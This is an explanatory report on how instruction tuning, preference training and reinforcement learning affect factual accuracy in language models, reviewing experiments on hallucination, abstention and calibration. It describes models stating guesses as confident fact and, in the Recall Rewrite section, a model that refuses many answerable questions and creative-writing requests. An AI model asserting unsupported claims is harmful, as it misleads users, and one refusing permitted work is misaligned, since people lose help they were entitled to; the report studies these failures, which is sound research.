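# How instruction tuning, continual fine-tuning and reward learning can make language models less factual

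## The stages of post-training and how factual errors are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers build one in two phases. During the first, pretraining, they run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and adjust its numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its predictions of the next token. Most of the facts a model can state come from this phase. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, since it may well respond to a question with more questions. The second phase, post-training, is everything developers do to the model afterwards.

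Post-training is needed to turn a base model into a chatbot, but it can also make the model state more falsehoods or fail on facts that the base model could recall. A false statement presented as fact is usually called a hallucination. To judge the experiments on this problem, readers need to know roughly what each stage of training does to a model and what researchers count as an error.

### From base model to assistant

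Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and the intermediate versions from every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, with more mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage to accustom the model to long documents. The developers deliberately included some instruction data in midtraining, so even the base model has seen requests with answers before post-training begins.

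Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with answers. It uses the same objective as pretraining on a different kind of text, raising the probability of each answer token by token. Instruction tuning is SFT on many kinds of requests, with answers that show how an assistant should respond. Continual fine-tuning is SFT of the same model on one topic or task after another. The SFT set for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before answering, had about 2.3 million examples, many of which repeated a prompt with a different answer. Other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers. The objective is the same for every answer, whether or not the model being trained has already learned the facts in it.

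The next stage is preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. In the older method, people mark the better answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This score is called a preference reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the second model and adjusts the main model's weights so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 Think went through DPO on 200,000 prompts with no human judgments. The preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model about fifty times smaller. Further training to imitate the large model's answers had made Olmo 3 worse, but the same kind of answer helped when it was paired with a bad one.

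In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 105,000 prompts in this stage. For mathematics, the checker gives 1 if the final answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Training on this kind of correct-answer reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For code, the checker runs tests, and for open-ended chat, another language model acts as judge.

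Much of the later evidence involves on-policy data and KL divergence. On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning uses it by design, SFT on QwQ's answers does not, and preference pairs can include it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes sampling some of the candidate answers from development versions of the model itself. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution over outputs differs from another. Many developers add a penalty on it during reinforcement learning to keep the model close to its starting point. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty and reported no instability.

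PopQA tests closed-book question answering, in which a model must answer from its weights alone, without documents or search tools. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 33.1% on it after SFT, 37.0% after DPO, 31.9% after reinforcement learning and 30.9% after a longer run of reinforcement learning. Over the same four versions, its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2% to 78.1%. In the smaller model, the PopQA score fell by only one point in the last stage. Repeated runs of PopQA typically vary by less than 0.2 points, so chance does not explain the larger model's six-point fall after DPO, but the cause cannot be determined from the scores alone.

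### Where a model keeps its facts

A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights. Nearly all current models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), an influential paper, treats the feed-forward network as a kind of lookup table, in which each "key" responds to a pattern in the text and its "value" makes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern more likely.

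Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall single facts. Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", early feed-forward layers add information associated with Beats Music to the subject's last token. Information about the relation, ownership, then passes to the end of the prompt, and attention in the upper layers extracts "Apple". Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

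This picture does not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed it for GPT and LLaMA models, but found that in Qwen models the earliest attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward ones. One of its three methods did not show this, which the paper attributes to the method itself. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size, 1.5 billion parameters, on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar facts. The model learned 1% of the unfamiliar facts when they updated only the attention weights, and 94% when they updated only the feed-forward weights. So the layers a model uses to recall facts may not be the ones where fine-tuning most easily stores new facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, still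 lists feed-forward storage and attention storage as two separate hypotheses, but the two may not be sharply separate. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) built very small models without feed-forward layers. Recall from the weights suffered most, but attention took over much of the storage.

### Four failures behind one wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and it answers the Stone Roses instead of Oasis. The model may never have learned the fact in pretraining. It may have answered correctly as a base model but lost that ability in further training, which is called factual forgetting. Or the weights may hold the fact, but this wording of the question does not elicit it. In each case the model also failed to abstain, meaning to decline to answer. Because this failure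 always accompanies one of the other three, people can easily confuse them.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tests whether a model lacks a fact or has encoded it but fails to recall it. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact. They counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied it in more than half of its attempts, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the passage. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions correctly without the passage, two of which reversed the direction (for example, asking for the band given the club instead of the club given the band). The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without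 step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the share they failed to recall fell to 11–12%. A long passage may also make guessing easier, though the researchers chose facts that the passage alone should not give away. A more serious limitation for this report is that the test examines each model at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether post-training caused any of the failures.

Measuring how fine-tuning affects a model's factual knowledge requires testing the same model before and after. Kaplan and colleagues first put each question to the base model under several different prompts. A fact generally counts as known if the base model produces it at least sometimes, and as new if it never does, but they kept only facts the model always got right and facts it never got right. They then fine-tuned the model and asked again about known facts that had not been in the training set. They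 call a wrong answer a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning, which is much narrower than the ordinary sense. A further test is needed to tell whether fine-tuning removed the fact from the weights or made it harder to retrieve.

Post-training also did not create many of the errors a model makes. Pretraining teaches a model to spread probability over plausible continuations. If an obscure chemist's date of birth appeared once or never in the training text, the model spreads probability over plausible dates after "was born on", and sampling one produces a fluent falsehood. Spelling and grammar are easy to learn because they recur constantly, but an isolated fact has to be learned from a few appearances. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, lacked 85% of the facts they tested, and the 27-billion-parameter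 model lacked 23%. Gemini 3 Pro had 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. These models had already been post-trained, so post-training may have contributed to the recall gap. The missing facts look like a limit of pretraining, since they become fewer as models grow. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, errors on the "unknown" facts predate post-training by design, because that group contained only facts the base model already failed on.

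Even when a model can retrieve a fact on request, it may fail to apply it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a scientist that fitted two candidates, added a detail that ruled one out, and asked them to choose. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model configurations. Many of these errors were not due to missing knowledge, because the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

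How much of the trouble with post-training is of this kind depends partly on what post-training changes. One influential view is that it adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. Laubrock (2026) tested this view in *Represented but misread* by training simple classifiers on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions. The classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether a negated statement was true, even in base models whose own answers did not use that information, and post-training fixed those answers. When the task was to say whether a person or an AI had written a text, post-training on average made the answers worse. Both tasks concern text that is already in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about recalled facts, but they show that a model's answers can get better or worse while classifiers can still read the relevant information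 from its internal states.

### Counting errors

The basic measures of factual error come from grading each answer to a set of closed-book questions as correct, wrong or abstained. For example, a model might be tested on the same 100 questions before and after a round of training. Before training, it gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and declines 40. After training, it declines none. It repeats its earlier 60 answers and gets 10 of the other 40 questions right and 30 wrong.

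| Measure | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 45% | 55% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 15% | 45% |
| Abstention rate | declined ÷ all questions | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | 75% | 55% |

Accuracy has risen by ten points and the number of false answers has tripled, although the model has lost no facts. Anyone who ranks models by accuracy will record this as an improvement, and a developer who trains for accuracy will get more of the same. Kalai and colleagues analyse this incentive in their account of why models guess. Published "hallucination rates" also need careful reading, since some authors divide the wrong answers by all questions and others by attempted ones. The first model's rate is 15% of all questions and 25% of attempted ones, while the second model's is 45% by either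 method.

In the reverse of this example, a model that has only become more cautious appears to have forgotten ten facts. Accuracy alone cannot identify any of the four failures. A drop in accuracy on questions the model once answered correctly does point to forgetting if the graders count abstentions separately. The PopQA scores for Olmo 3 don't separate them, so the fall after reinforcement learning could reflect lost facts, poorer retrieval or more frequent refusals to guess. The error rate and the abstention rate together reveal a failure to abstain. Accuracy on attempted questions measures how reliable the model's answers are when it gives them, but a model can raise this score by answering only easy questions. Calderon and colleagues grade each question this way, excluding responses that are neither right nor wrong. This did little harm in their data because such responses were under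 5% of the total, but it would hide much of the difference between a cautious model and one that guesses readily. None of these measures distinguishes a fact the model never learned from one it cannot retrieve. Making that distinction requires the kind of cued test described above.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The common summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

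$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If the second model above attaches 90% confidence to everything, its calibration error is 35 points. If it attaches 55% to everything, the error is zero, but it still makes 45 false statements and its confidence doesn't show which ones they are. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is harder to do well on. The model that always reports 55% scores about 0.25, hardly better than if it reported 50% on every answer. Calibration matters for the fourth failure because a model needs a usable signal of its uncertainty to abstain well, but it doesn't guarantee that the model acts on that signal. For this reason, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of errors in reasoning models, lists the decision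 to answer or withhold as a separate thing to evaluate.

A long answer, such as a forty-sentence biography, is seldom entirely right or wrong, so graders split it into single claims, check each against a reference and report the share that the reference supports. This share is called claim-level precision, and FActScore is a well-known benchmark that measures it. Answers with the same precision can contain different numbers of false claims. A short answer with 18 true claims out of 20 and a longer one with 45 out of 50 both have a precision of 90%, but the longer one has five false claims instead of two. Precision also doesn't account for what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by making fewer claims, and a rise after post-training may reflect shorter answers more than better knowledge.

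## How instruction tuning teaches a model to answer beyond its knowledge

Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, such as a much larger model or a volunteer using a search engine. These answers may contain facts that the model being trained has not learned, but training still pushes it to state them as flatly as facts it has learned. Several researchers argued between 2021 and 2023 that this amounts to training models to make things up. Later experiments support the core of this argument, but they also suggest that the obvious remedy, training a model only on facts it has already learned, is hard to carry out and can make the model refuse questions it could have answered.

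### The behaviour-cloning argument

The argument goes back at least to Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning means training a system to copy an expert's demonstrations, and SFT is behaviour cloning applied to text. Gao's point is that the expert acts on information the copy lacks. Suppose a person answers a question from memory, or after looking something up, and call what she knows *h*. The model sees the question and her answer *x* but never sees *h*. The best it can do is match the distribution of answers averaged over everything she might have known:

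$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to picking an *h* at random, in proportion to its plausibility, and then writing what a person who had observed it would write. A perfect imitator therefore states a guess as firmly as someone who had checked the fact. Gao stresses that nothing in the output marks the guess. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators learns from them to ask for information that only they needed.

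Gao applied the same reasoning to base models, since pretraining also imitates writers who knew more than the model does. The argument alone therefore doesn't show that instruction tuning makes the problem worse. The two stages differ in the text they use. Web text includes doubts, corrections and unanswered questions, while instruction-tuning datasets consist almost entirely of requests followed by competent replies.

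John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the idea to a wider audience in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he described a language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts from its training text. He described fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph and outputs tokens. If fine-tuning mostly changes the function and leaves the graph unchanged, then training on answers that go beyond the graph teaches the function to produce output the graph doesn't support.

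Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out the argument in full and limits it to requests for facts from the model's own memory, which excludes tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. If the model knows the answer to a factual question, SFT strengthens the link between that sort of question and the model's existing knowledge. If it doesn't, the model may memorise the question and answer, which does little harm or good, or it may generalise from them and learn to answer without knowing the answer. Developers can't just leave out the harmful examples, because they don't know what the model knows.

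### One training example and two models

An example from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, shows both cases. The user quotes a line of lyrics and asks which song it comes from and who wrote it. The reference answer is "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, written by John Lennon. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked the base version of Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, the same question in five wordings, twice each. It named "Beautiful Day" by U2 all ten times.

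If a model can identify the song, training it to answer "Dear Prudence" makes that answer more likely and also reinforces a process it can use again, recalling a title from a lyric and giving it as the answer. Qwen links this lyric to U2 instead. Training still makes "Dear Prudence" more likely after this question, and Qwen may memorise the pair, but it can apply only the form of the answer to the next lyric, giving a title and a writer without expressing doubt.

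The reference answer is true, so fact-checking the dataset would not have removed it. Another OpenAssistant answer, that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, is also true and would have stayed in. Qwen's base model gave 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. First, fine-tuning normally updates all the weights, including those that store facts, so the model may simply learn the song. The next section covers controlled experiments on this question. Second, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, reported fewer hallucinations after SFT than in the base model. But that paper measured hallucination as information that did not appear in a text in the prompt, such as a detail added to a summary. Goldberg had set aside this kind of task, so the result is weak evidence about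 recall from memory.

### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into something testable. When a model has no useful associations for a group of training questions, it can still lower its loss by settling on whichever single distribution of answers does least badly across the group. They call this a "blind guess":

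$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,D_{\text{unf}}} L\bigl(P(y),\, s_i\bigr)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the training signal for question $x_i$, and $L$ is the loss. The distribution does not depend on the question, and in SFT it is the overall mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on this mix whenever a new question is also unfamiliar.

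A test of this idea used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One model was trained on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. The other was trained on a set in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted toward equal odds on all four letters, and the second's toward an even split between B and C.

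A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model instead abstained more often as the questions became less familiar. They then assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, and this model abstained just as often on questions it could answer as on questions it couldn't. Examples of abstention therefore teach a model when to abstain only if they match the gaps in its knowledge, and Goldberg had pointed out that those gaps are hard to find.

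Goldberg thought reinforcement learning would solve the problem, because made-up answers would score badly in the long run. Kang and colleagues found that this depends on the reward. They gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was −3, and abstained when it was 0. Goldberg had suggested scoring abstention between right and wrong answers, and had warned that the balance would be hard to get right.

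These tests isolate the mechanism most cleanly, but the models are several generations old and the answers are short. The blind guess in a multiple-choice exam is a letter, while in a biography it would have to be something less specific, such as a tendency to supply dates, spouses and early careers.

### Copying style, borrowing phrases and ignoring documents

In 2023, developers were increasingly fine-tuning open base models on ChatGPT's outputs. Goldberg argued that because the two models have learned different facts, this would train the open model to make up facts it lacked. It might also train the open model to decline questions it could answer, if ChatGPT had declined them because it lacked the facts.

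Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues studied such imitation models that year in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters thought the imitations were close to ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that they had closed little of the gap in ability. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) summarise the lesson in *Gradual Learning*, saying that the models learn the style of the training answers much more than the facts in them, and so state inaccuracies with confidence.

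The practice has since become routine, as in Olmo 3 Think. Larger instruction sets have improved many abilities, but they don't seem to have solved this problem. Becker and colleagues compared a Qwen 3 4B model trained on 3,468 OpenAssistant examples with one trained on Tülu 3, a much larger public mixture. The Tülu model averaged 74.2% on four general benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for the OpenAssistant model, with gains in coding and instruction following. When each model wrote biographies of 500 people, 34.4% of the Tülu model's claims were true, compared with 36.0% of the OpenAssistant model's.

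Instruction-tuned models can copy words from their training answers as well as style. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues reported that fully fine-tuned models inserted words from training answers on similar subjects into new answers where they were false. Models tuned with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices, mainly learned how to open a reply and what tone to take. The copied words fit the blind-guess account reasonably well, since a model that lacks the right detail has to supply some detail, and the training answers contain many. But the words could equally come from damage to stored facts, and readers can't tell which from the wording of a wrong answer.

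Another kind of overfitting affects how a model uses documents in the prompt. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. Early in instruction tuning, the models followed the passages more often. As tuning went on, they went back to answering from memory, even as their scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. The paper traces this to training examples in which the passage only repeats what the model already knows. The model can answer these correctly from memory, and training rewards it for doing so. Rewarding answers without regard to where they came from causes both this failure to use available information and the failure of Gao's imitator, which acts as if it had information it lacks.

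Filtering the training data seems to help with this failure too. Thulke and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Becker and colleagues, removed examples whose answers departed from the supplied documents, and the resulting models stayed closer to their sources.

### Training a model on its own answers

If the trouble is that the writer knows more than the model, one remedy is to have the model write the answers, as Lin, Gao and colleagues proposed in *FLAME* (2024). In a preliminary experiment, they had a base model write biographies from memory and again with retrieved documents, then trained the same model separately on each set. The biographies written with documents were more accurate, but training on them made the model less factual than training on those written from memory. This suggests that cleaning up the training data may not fix hallucination. It is also what we would expect from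 Gao's argument, because the documents correspond to the unseen *h*.

FLAME keeps the human-written answers for prompts that don't require facts from memory. For the rest, the base model writes the answers, guided by a few worked examples because it can't yet follow instructions. FLAME then trains the model on preferences using DPO. Lin and colleagues had found that ordinary preference rewards favour long, detailed answers, which give the model more chances to make false claims. So for factual prompts they added pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by how well retrieved evidence supported their claims. In their evaluation, the full method made models more factual without weakening their ability to follow instructions.

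When Becker and colleagues rebuilt FLAME's SFT stage for Qwen 3 4B, it did slightly worse than ordinary SFT. They did not repeat the preference stage, so the result doesn't refute FLAME as a whole. It does expose a weakness in assuming that what a base model writes is what it knows. Base models also invent things, and training on those inventions may reinforce them.

### Checking each claim against the base model

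Becker and colleagues compared this approach with three alternatives, training every version on the same OpenAssistant prompts with the same settings. One alternative, the existing method UNIT<sub>cut</sub>, starts from the human answers and removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. Another, the new method Evidence Rewrite, starts from the base model's own answers, as FLAME does. It then checks each claim against Wikipedia and rewrites the answer using only the claims that pass.

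The main proposal, Recall Rewrite, tests what the base model can recall. GPT-5 mini splits each human answer into single claims, 18.5 on average, and picks out those that depend on knowledge. It writes five standalone questions for each of these, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a confirming answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The method requires two confirmations in case one question gives the answer away, and it allows some contradictions because vague questions can have several right answers. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

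For Qwen 3 4B, this procedure removed 8,199 of 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims and turned 302 answers into refusals. "Dear Prudence" was one of them.

The table gives results on two tests with 500 subjects each. The subjects in WildHalu are people, places and other things of the kind users ask chatbots about, and roughly half have no Wikipedia page. In Bios, the model writes biographies of people who have one. The counts of false claims are calculated from the published percentages and rounded.

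| Training data for Qwen 3 4B | WildHalu refusals | True claims | False claims | Bios refusals | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers (standard SFT) | 2 | 8,059 | 2,460 | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| FLAME, SFT stage only | 6 | 7,882 | 2,920 | 6 | 5,066 | 9,830 |
| UNIT<sub>cut</sub> | 0 | 8,111 | 1,880 | 3 | 5,043 | 6,140 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 1,950 | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 |
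| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 1,160 | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite makes the fewest false claims by a wide margin. On biographies it avoids about 7,000 false claims but loses 2,500 true ones, which most users would accept. The tradeoff is worse on WildHalu, where it avoids about 1,300 false claims but loses 1,900 true ones. UNIT<sub>cut</sub> looks better here than its middling rank in the paper suggests, because it cuts false claims by roughly a quarter to a third and loses almost no true ones.

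The main metric is a version of FActScore that counts a refusal as fully true. On biographies, it rises from 34.1 with standard SFT to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite. But the Recall Rewrite model refused half of the prompts, and when it did write a biography, 56.2% of its claims were true. Becker and colleagues say the higher score reflects a more conservative policy and should not be read as better factual writing at equal coverage.

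One experiment in the paper suggests that the refusals in the training data don't explain everything. It kept the prompts, the number of ordinary answers (1,777) and the number of refusals (302) the same, and varied only which factual claims stayed in the ordinary answers. When the base model knew all of those claims, the trained model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, the trained model refused 13, and when it knew none, 4. The share of true claims was 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1%, respectively. So the 302 refusals taught the model very little about when to refuse if the other answers kept asserting things it didn't know. Kang and colleagues' randomly placed "I don't know" answers had failed in much the same way.

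This is the most direct evidence that the behaviour-cloning argument applies to real instruction data and a fairly recent model. But it covers only one model and one dataset, and the answers also became shorter as the share of known claims fell. It is also odd that the results were flat between removing none of the unknown claims and removing half of them. If each unknown claim did a little harm, removing half should have helped.

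On biographies, most of Recall Rewrite's lead still depends on having enough refusals in the training data alongside the known claims. In another experiment, the researchers kept the standard filter but cut the refusals from 302 to 100. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were true, slightly below UNIT<sub>cut</sub>'s 45.1%.

The Recall Rewrite model also refuses too often. UnknownBench mixes answerable questions with questions about things that don't exist. In the part that swaps invented concepts into real questions, the model refused 79.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 50.7% after standard SFT. Judging by the published precision figures, it also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. On a test of following instructions, it declined 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those were requests for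 creative writing. Its general ability otherwise barely changed, averaging 68.9% on the four benchmarks, down from 69.8%.

Some of this caution probably comes from errors in the probing. The base model gave no contradicting answers for 19.2% of the removed claims. The pipeline also cut one answer's claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, although the base model gave the right year nine times out of ten. It cut the claim because its questions asked for both the city and the year, and the model named the wrong city three times.

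Recall Rewrite also improved Olmo 3 7B, but the gains were smaller. The share of true claims in biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, with 120 refusals. The Allen Institute's fully post-trained version reached 51.8% and made more true claims, though it refused 229 times and did worse on WildHalu. Nobody has yet shown whether Recall Rewrite would improve a pipeline that includes these later post-training stages.

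The method would also have to run at scale. The pipeline cost $43.98 for 3,468 examples, a little over a cent each. At that rate, the 2.3 million SFT examples of Olmo 3 Think would cost about $29,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But answers with long reasoning contain far more claims, and the base model's knowledge must be tested again for each new base model. Becker and colleagues present the method more as a diagnostic tool than as a finished recipe.

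### Limiting confidence instead of removing claims

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, leave the answers as they are and change the loss. They began with 265,568 prompts from real users and answers written by DeepSeek-V3, extracted about 3.3 million factual claims, and gave each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1 for how poorly supported it was. A sentence that depends on an earlier, riskier one inherits the higher score. The training loss is

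$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t\,\bigl[-\log(1-p_t)\bigr]$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the training answer, $N$ is the number of tokens in factual claims and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual loss pushes $p_t$ up. The extra term pushes it down, and more strongly as $p_t$ approaches 1. Its weight $\alpha_t$ equals the sentence's risk, but only for tokens that belong to a factual claim and are already the model's first choice, and only if they would remain so after the intended reduction. In effect, the model may learn a doubtful claim but not become too sure of it.

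The risk score depends on how well a sentence is supported, not on whether the model being trained knows it. "Dear Prudence" is true and easy to support, so it would presumably pass with a low score, and Qwen would still learn to assert it. PRISM is therefore a weaker test of the behaviour-cloning argument than Recall Rewrite.

The average over three factual tests rose only slightly, from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen 3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen 3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen 3 4B, changing λ moved the average by as much, and a λ of 0.01 put the average below that of ordinary SFT.

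The tests also may not show whether a model has become more reliable when it answers from memory. Xu and colleagues used PopQA and TriviaQA but supplied five retrieved passages with each question, and their remaining test scores whether an output agrees with a reference text. All three depend heavily on using a text in the prompt, so a model could improve on them just by reading more carefully. That would still be welcome, given what Goyal and colleagues found. The paper's closest equivalent to a closed-book test is MMLU, where PRISM gained 0.7 points on the smallest model and lost 0.7 and 3.0 on the other two.

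### Whether known facts are safe to train on

Li and colleagues have evidence that training on facts a model already has can do some harm, although all of these remedies assume it is harmless. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B only on facts that the base model sometimes got right. Before training, Qwen2 had answered 34,426 questions correctly on every attempt when it always chose its most probable token. After training, it failed every such attempt on 3,192 of them, about 9%. For Llama 3 the figure was about 1%. Training also enabled Qwen2 to answer some questions it had never answered correctly before, even though they weren't in the training set. A retest of the untrained model showed that chance explains some of these changes but not most of the pattern.

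The training set contained no facts that were wholly new to the model, so imitating a better-informed writer can't explain the losses. They look more like the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured, in which training on some facts interferes with others. Neither Becker and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested the base model on their questions before fine-tuning, so some of the false claims they counted may come from facts the model lost during fine-tuning. A dataset that teaches a model when to hold back would not restore those facts.

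## What happens when fine-tuning adds facts the model did not know

Instruction data mixes facts with style, refusals and many kinds of task, so it is hard to isolate the effect of new facts on a model. To do so, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned one base model on thousands of short questions with one right answer. They varied how many of the answers were new to the model and tested it on other questions. The new facts did almost no harm when training stopped early, but when training went on long enough for the model to learn them, it began to miss questions it could previously answer.

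The base model was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized model from Google. The questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from entries in the Wikidata database. The training questions covered 12 kinds of fact, including birthplaces, spouses and record labels. No person, place or other entity appeared in both the training and test sets, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining.

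### Testing what the base model knows

The experiment depends on knowing which facts are new to the model. The researchers tested this with SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Before each question, they showed the model four solved questions of the same kind so that it would answer in the right format. The choice of examples affects the answer, so they repeated this with ten different sets. For each set, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). $P_{\text{Correct}}$ is the share of the resulting 170 answers per question that are correct, calculated separately for greedy answers ($T=0$) and sampled ones ($T>0$).

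| Category | Definition | Example | Right answer | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = 1$ | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | $0 < P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) < 1$ | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = 0$ and $P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0) > 0$ | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
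| Unknown | $P_{\text{Correct}} = 0$ at both settings | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

The first three categories count as Known. About a third of the 81,700 training questions were Unknown, roughly a quarter were HighlyKnown, and roughly a quarter were MaybeKnown.

The Unknown label seems mostly accurate. Even after fine-tuning, no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. The grading required an exact match with the reference answer, which can reject a correct paraphrase, but when the researchers checked 100 answers graded as wrong, 90 were wrong. Ambiguous questions can also cause errors, as in the Benedict example. Several American towns have that name, so the model may know about the one in Hubbard County but be unable to tell that the question is about it.

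The boundaries between neighbouring categories are less reliable. When Li and colleagues retested the untrained Qwen2-7B, 22% of the MaybeKnown facts changed category, compared with 9% of the HighlyKnown facts, none of which dropped as far as WeaklyKnown or Unknown. SliCK is therefore good enough to compare groups of thousands of facts, but a single label may be wrong.

### Why the length of training matters

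Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of relations (kinds of fact), but the share of Unknown examples ranged from none to all. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point the model answered every training question correctly. The researchers also recorded results at early stopping, the epoch with the highest accuracy on a separate set of development questions, which usually came after 5 to 10 epochs.

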